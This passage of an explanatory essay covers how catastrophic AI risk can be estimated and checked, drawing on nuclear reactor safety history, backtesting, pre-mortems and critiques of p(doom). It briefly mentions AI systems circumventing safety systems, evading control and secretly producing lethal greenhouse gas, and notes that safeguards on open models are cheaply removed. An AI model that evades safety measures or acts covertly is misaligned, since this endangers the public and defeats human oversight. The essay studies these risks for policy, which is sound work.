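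By the first reading, the developers' public documents fall short or leave the question open. OpenAI writes that it estimates the severity and probability of harm from cyberattack, from chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and from loss of control, but its framework describes the tiers in words and gives no such estimates. Anthropic announced that its Risk Reports would "quantify risk across all our deployed models". The August report gives an explicit chain of claims, not just a list of test scores, but it states its main conclusions in terms such as "low" and "very unlikely". Either company may have unpublished figures, which the Commission can now ask to see.

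## How can a model of an unseen catastrophe be checked?

If a developer gave the European Commission its estimate of a catastrophic risk, the Commission could not check the figure against outcomes. An insurer can compare a model of flood risk with decades of flood records, but there is no such record for AI catastrophes, and the people who model them hope there never will be. Jackson and colleagues point out that nobody can show a risk model is valid without outcomes to test it on, but waiting for those outcomes would defeat the model's purpose.

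As in the earlier example of epidemics, years without a catastrophe do very little to show whether a model's estimate is right. Someone who initially considered a yearly chance of 0.1% and one of 1% equally likely would, after ten years without a catastrophe, be only 52% confident in the lower figure.

### The reactor safety study

Nuclear engineers faced this problem half a century ago. US regulators used to argue that even the worst reactor accident would harm nobody outside the plant, because physical barriers would contain it. In 1966 experts recognised that a melting core in a large reactor could break through those barriers. Regulators then had to argue that such accidents were very unlikely, which required estimates of their probability.

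The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) published its first full set of reactor risk estimates in 1975, in the study known as WASH-1400. A team under Norman Rasmussen, an engineer at MIT, analysed two reactors with fault trees and event trees. The team estimated that a reactor's core would melt about once in 20,000 years of operation. It also found that most of the risk came from small leaks, equipment faults and human errors rather than the large pipe breaks that regulators had concentrated on.

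The study drew heavy criticism. In 1978 a review group under the physicist Harold Lewis approved of the method but could not tell whether the probabilities were too high or too low. The group also thought Rasmussen's team had greatly understated the uncertainty. In January 1979 the NRC announced that it no longer considered the overall risk estimate reliable.

Two months later a valve stuck open at Three Mile Island. The operators misread what was happening and cut back the emergency cooling, and about half the core melted. Rasmussen's team had ranked this kind of accident highly, in which human error makes a small leak worse. Investigators called for wider use of probabilistic methods, and the NRC later adopted a benchmark of no more than one damaged core per 10,000 reactor-years.

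The accident supported the ranking of causes much better than it supported the estimated meltdown rate. American commercial reactors had run for roughly 450 reactor-years by then, so at the estimated rate of one meltdown per 20,000 reactor-years, the chance of seeing one so early was only about 2%. A single accident can't establish the true rate.

People who build AI risk models often cite this history as a reason to publish imperfect numbers early, and it partly supports them. Rasmussen's team had written down its assumptions, so Lewis's group had something specific to criticise. Rasmussen's study also drew attention to neglected accidents, even though its error ranges were poor. Touzet and colleagues credit risk modelling with part of the safety gains in nuclear power and aviation, though its effect is hard to separate from that of better designs and training.

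The comparison with nuclear power fails because AI risk modellers lack comparable evidence. Rasmussen's team had failure records for pumps and valves, reactor designs changed slowly, and the components could not act to circumvent safety systems, as an AI system might. The nuclear industry was also lucky that the containment at Three Mile Island largely held, which let engineers learn from a core meltdown without a mass-casualty disaster. AI developers may not get such a survivable warning.

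### Checking the parts

In backtesting, a modeller sets the inputs to those of a past year and compares the output with what happened. This works best for common, smaller losses such as fraud. Even then, the result depends on which record of losses the modeller uses, because sources differ widely on damage, as Jackson and colleagues note. An output of $100 billion for a year's cybercrime would be six times the losses reported in complaints to the FBI, but a fifth of the survey-based estimate of $500 billion.

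A good fit to small losses is also weak evidence that a model is right about large ones. Suppose that 100 attacks a year cost over $1 million each, and that the number falls tenfold with every tenfold increase in cost. Ten attacks a year then cost over $10 million, and one attack in a century costs over $10 billion. If the number falls twentyfold instead, five attacks a year cost over $10 million, and one attack in 1,600 years costs over $10 billion. The two estimates differ by a factor of two for attacks costing over $10 million, which is less than the disagreement between sources of data, but by a factor of sixteen for attacks costing over $10 billion, for which there are no data.

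Analysts can backtest warnings as well as models. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, senior US officials feared that terrorists would use weapons of mass destruction. According to Homeland Security News Wire's *History of Hype and the Possibility of a Dystopian Future*, terrorists in the following decades only experimented with crude versions of these weapons that killed few people. Anyone who gave a high probability to such an attack in those years should count this against their method. But the article warns that AI and synthetic biology may let terrorists create pathogens that earlier militants could not. If so, a model that fits those decades well could be badly wrong about the next decade.

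Testing a single component avoids some of these problems. The laboratory trial of beginners was such a test. The median forecaster expected 27% of the people with AI to complete the core tasks, and 5% did. Jackson and colleagues recommend comparing a trial's result with the risk model's estimate before putting the result into the model, because once the result replaces the estimate, the two agree automatically. But a successful test of one component shows nothing about the others. A ransomware model could have the right chance of success and still be wrong by a factor of ten about the number of gangs. Multiplying correct figures for single steps can also give a wrong result if the steps are not independent.

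A modeller who has nothing outside the model to compare it with can at least test whether its conclusions hold when the inputs change. One such check uses Shapley values, which SaferAI also used to divide up AI's effect on cyber harm. The modeller adds the causes one at a time, in every possible order, and averages each cause's contribution in dollars.

In the invented ransomware example, AI added $51.6 million a year to the harm. More attempts alone would have added $19.2 million and a better chance of success alone $18 million. If the extra attempts come first, they contribute $19.2 million. If they come second, they contribute what is left after the better chance of success, which is 51.6 − 18 = $33.6 million. The Shapley values are the averages over the two orders:

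Attempts: (19.2 + 33.6) ÷ 2 = $26.4 million

Chance of success: (18 + 32.4) ÷ 2 = $25.2 million

Suppose a second expert thinks AI doubles the chance of success instead of multiplying it by 1.75. The values become $28.8 million for attempts and $33.6 million for the chance of success, which reverses their order. A security team should not choose between limiting attempts and blocking attacks based on a ranking this fragile. If attempts had ranked first with every expert's inputs, the team would have better grounds for acting, but the experts could all be making the same mistake.

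### Comparing models

Weather forecasters run several models and combine them, giving more weight to those that have predicted well. Participants in the workshop that Jackson and colleagues describe wanted AI risk modellers to use several models too. When models with different assumptions agree, their results deserve more confidence, and when they disagree, the difference shows which assumption matters most. The ranking of safeguards may be more useful than the estimates of total harm. If one model puts yearly harm at $40 million and another at $400 million, but both show that better email filters prevent more harm than staff training, a company can buy the filters without knowing which total is right.

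Combining several models is harder for AI risk than for weather, for two reasons. Weather forecasters learn every day which of their models did best, whereas AI risk modellers would have to judge how much weight to give each model. Agreement between models is also good evidence only if the models are independent. Two teams that use the same benchmark and consult the same specialists will tend to agree even when both are wrong, and simulated experts based on similar AI models add little independence.

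A cheaper comparison needs only one team, which asks its experts to estimate the total harm directly as well as each step, then compares the direct estimate with the product of the step estimates. If the product is $100 million and the same experts directly estimate $1 billion, either the model leaves something out or the experts have not thought through what their estimates imply. SaferAI would like to make this comparison for its cyber models but has lacked the expert time and money.

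### Predictions that can fail

A modeller can also commit to predictions before there is evidence to test them. *A Pre-mortem on The First Major AI-Enabled Terrorism Event*, published by the Belfer Center in October 2026, ends with nine falsifiable predictions about how the first such attack may occur. In a pre-mortem, people imagine that a disaster has already happened and work out what led to it. Casper, Kamachee, Weinstock and Juelich trace how mistakes by developers, distributors and governments could contribute to a cyber, biological or chemical attack.

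Casper discussed the work in a Harvard Gazette interview, *Is it already too late to reduce catastrophic AI risk?* (2026). His team counts an event as major if it causes more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage. His claim that "Something's eventually going to happen" has no date, so no observation could refute it. He also expects that a very large attack would probably involve either a poorly safeguarded closed model or an open-weight model, which anyone can download. This prediction is much easier to test because an attack through a well-protected closed model would count against it, but nobody can test it until an attack happens.

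His most testable prediction is about when open-weight models will catch up with today's closed ones. They have stayed about six months behind, so he thinks one might match the cyber capabilities of Mythos 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol by around Christmas 2026. Suppose a match by then is 80% likely if the lag is steady and 20% likely if it is growing. Someone who had thought the two cases equally likely would, after seeing a match, be 80% confident that the lag is steady. That would improve a risk model's estimate of when attackers get a capability, but not its estimate of how many would use it. The prediction also needs an agreed test, because a weaker model could appear to match a much stronger one on a saturated benchmark such as Cybench.

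Small details in a question's wording can decide whether a forecast is judged correct. In one survey, the Forecasting Research Institute asked when a government would restrict the release of an AI system because of its dangers. A directive later suspended foreigners' access to Anthropic's Mythos 5 and Fable 5, but it did not count because the question required a restriction on the release itself and both models were already out. Forecasters who expected early government action may feel that events proved them right, but anyone could claim that afterwards if the rule for judging forecasts were not written in advance.

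### What a lower bound is good for

All of these checks apply to the scenarios that a model contains. *Dark Speculation* (Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues, 2025) argues that the central limit of current analysis is that nobody can list all the catastrophes that might be assigned a probability. It also describes the "Lucretius problem", the tendency to infer future risks only from past experience. The paper proposes generating and refining catastrophic scenarios systematically and combining this with quantitative estimates. This should produce a longer list of scenarios, but it can't show when the list is complete.

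If a model's estimates for the scenarios it includes are about right, leaving others out makes its total a lower bound. A regulator can therefore use an incomplete model to conclude that a system is over a limit on expected harm, but not that it is safe. Suppose the limit is $5 billion a year and a model of nine scenarios gives $2 billion. The regulator can't conclude that the system is safe, because the missing scenarios might add $1 billion or $20 billion. If the nine came to $6 billion, the regulator could conclude that the system was over the limit, since the missing scenarios can't reduce the harm from the others.

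Ranking safeguards is less demanding. Suppose that, in a model, one safeguard prevents $500 million in harm a year and another, at the same price, prevents $200 million. The first remains the better choice unless the second prevents at least $300 million more than the first each year in unmodelled scenarios. That is possible, but the buyer knows how large the omission would have to be to change the ranking.

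A model can omit a large part of the risk if it leaves out a whole use of AI. *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Terrorism*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, predicts that propaganda and recruitment will be among terrorists' most important uses of AI. A model that starts with a terrorist trying to make a weapon would omit these uses and any safeguard that reduces recruitment.

### Attackers and defenders adapt

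Most current models hold tactics and defences fixed, but Jackson and colleagues point out that attackers and defenders adapt both during an attack and from month to month. Suppose gangs make 200 phishing attempts a year, of which 10% succeed, and attempts using stolen passwords would succeed 6% of the time. A new filter cuts the success rate of phishing to 2%. If the gangs keep phishing, successful attacks fall from 20 to 4 a year. If they all switch to stolen passwords, successful attacks fall only to 12, so the filter prevents 8 a year instead of the 16 that a model with fixed tactics would predict.

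Users can also switch from one AI model to another. Casper told the Harvard Gazette that retraining an open model to remove its safeguards costs at most a few thousand dollars, and that a search of Hugging Face turns up about 15,000 models altered this way. A good filter on a closed model may therefore only delay a patient attacker until an open model matches its capabilities. A risk model that treats the filter as a permanent barrier would overstate its value.

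Defenders can cause a model to overestimate the risk, for example by using AI to find and repair flaws in their own software. Modellers can represent both sides with agent-based models, in which many simulated attackers and defenders follow rules and react to each other. But these models need many more parameters, and nobody has good data on how quickly criminal gangs change their methods.

Adaptation also makes predictions harder to check. If a risk model predicts a rise in ransomware attacks and companies respond by installing better defences, the rise may never happen, and the prediction will look wrong because people acted on it. A careful modeller therefore states which defences a prediction assumes. Jackson and colleagues suggest keeping a running record of the assumption behind each parameter, with its evidence and a level of confidence. Modellers would then review the affected assumptions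 when a much more capable AI system or a new type of attack appeared, without waiting for a scheduled review.

### When the analysis itself is wrong

Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2010), in *Probing the Improbable*, pointed out that a very small probability is only as reliable as the argument behind it. One of their cases was the safety of particle colliders, where physicists had argued that a disaster was almost impossible. The argument might contain a flaw in its theory, its model or its arithmetic, and a full estimate has to include that possibility:

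P(disaster) = P(disaster | sound) × P(sound) + P(disaster | flawed) × P(flawed)

Suppose an analysis puts the risk at one in a billion. There is a one in a thousand chance that the analysis is flawed, and if it is, the risk is one in a thousand. Then

P(disaster) = 10⁻⁹ × 0.999 + 10⁻³ × 10⁻³ ≈ 10⁻⁶

The total risk is about one in a million, a thousand times the calculated figure of one in a billion. Nearly all of it comes from the possibility that the analysis is flawed, so lowering the calculated figure to one in a trillion would change the total almost not at all. If independent reviewers reduced the chance of a flaw to one in ten thousand, the total risk would fall to about one in ten million.

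The figure of one in a thousand for the risk if the analysis is flawed is itself a judgement, because a flawed analysis gives people little idea of the true risk. But the argument still limits how low a risk anyone can claim in practice. In CARMA's method, the lowest likelihood band covers anything rarer than one in a trillion. If the risk under a flawed analysis is again one in a thousand, assessors could use that band only if the chance of a flaw were below one in a billion, and no analysis of an AI system comes close to that. A formal proof of safety would have the same problem, because it might rest on a wrong description of the system or its surroundings.

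The possibility that a model is flawed matters less when the estimated risk is larger. If a model gives a 5% risk and has a 10% chance of being flawed, the overall risk lies between 4.5% and 14.5%, whatever the risk in the flawed case. The possibility of a flaw therefore counts most against claims that a risk is tiny. A developer who makes such a claim has to defend the quality of the whole analysis, while reporting a substantial risk requires much less precision.

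### The case against numbers

Some critics think people should not put probabilities on AI catastrophes. The best-known such probability is p(doom), a person's guess at the chance that AI causes an existential catastrophe. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) reports that the AI safety scientist Roman Yampolskiy puts it at 99.99%, while the AI researcher Yann LeCun calls any figure a wild guess and considers the event much less likely than a nuclear holocaust. Some people use "doom" to mean extinction, and others use it to mean the collapse of civilisation or a loss of control, so two people's estimates may be for different events.

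The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argued in 2024 that probabilities of existential risk from AI are too unreliable to guide policy. An estimate can be based on similar past cases, as in car insurance, or on a well-tested theory, as with the path of an asteroid. Neither is available for AI catastrophe, so estimates depend on subjective judgement. Even a good record of forecasting common events doesn't settle whose judgement to trust about very rare ones.

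Forecasts of AI risk also lack a clear baseline. Climate scientists can describe a future in which nobody tries to cut emissions, but AI companies make their systems controllable partly so that customers will buy them. A forecast that assumes "no new safeguards" therefore depends on where each expert draws the line between safety work and ordinary product development.

An essay in Breakthrough Journal took a similar position in November 2026. Its two writers, who have long criticised environmental predictions of catastrophe, are sceptical of p(doom) and of seemingly precise claims about catastrophic risk. They accept that people could use AI to do great damage but think extinction gets too much attention in the debate. They cite a 2025 RAND study that ruled out extinction by nuclear war because there are too few warheads, but found it plausible that an AI system could secretly produce enough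 greenhouse gas to kill everyone. They object that an AI system with that much hidden industry could presumably make more warheads.

This is a good objection, and the critics could make it because RAND had described how each catastrophe would happen. They also want people to examine the pathways to catastrophe and the assumptions behind the mathematics, which is much of what a risk modeller does. Their objection is strong against a single estimate of the probability of doom, but weaker against an estimate for ransomware, which is based on incidents, prices and known methods.

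Modellers reply that explicit numbers expose disagreement, but the numbers cover only the steps the modeller chose. Experts might accept the estimate for each step and still reject the total because they think the model leaves out something important, such as governments intervening once damage becomes visible. A published total would then hide their disagreement, so modellers should report objections to a model's structure along with the range of estimates.

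Other critics would keep the mathematics but replace the single probability. Lohn (2026), in *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk*, recommends belief and plausibility, two measures that distinguish evidence against a claim from a lack of evidence. Belief is the weight of evidence for the claim, and plausibility is one minus the weight of evidence against it. If evidence with a weight of 0.05 supports the claim that a catastrophe will happen and evidence with a weight of 0.60 contradicts it, belief is 0.05 and plausibility is 0.40. The gap of 0.35 is the weight that neither supports nor contradicts the claim, and a single estimate of 20% would hide it. People still have to judge the weights, though, and a decision-maker who has to compare costs may find such a wide interval hard to use.

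*Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness* (2026) proposes that governments consider a wide range of plausible scenarios and build the abilities they would need to respond, rather than rank a few threats and prepare for those. An ability that helps in many scenarios is valuable even if nobody knows which one is most likely. But governments with limited budgets still have to choose between abilities, and for that they need at least a rough idea of how likely the scenarios are.

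How good a probability has to be depends on the decision. Suppose a safeguard would halve the yearly chance of a catastrophe that costs $1 trillion. If it costs $5 million a year, it is worth buying when that chance is above

5 million ÷ (0.5 × 1 trillion) = 0.001%

An analyst who puts the chance of the catastrophe at 0.002% and one who puts it at 0.3% should both support the safeguard, although their estimates differ by a factor of 150. If the safeguard instead cost $1 billion a year, the chance would have to be above 0.2% to justify it, and only the second analyst should support it. They would then have to settle their disagreement, and ten years without a catastrophe would barely help them do so.
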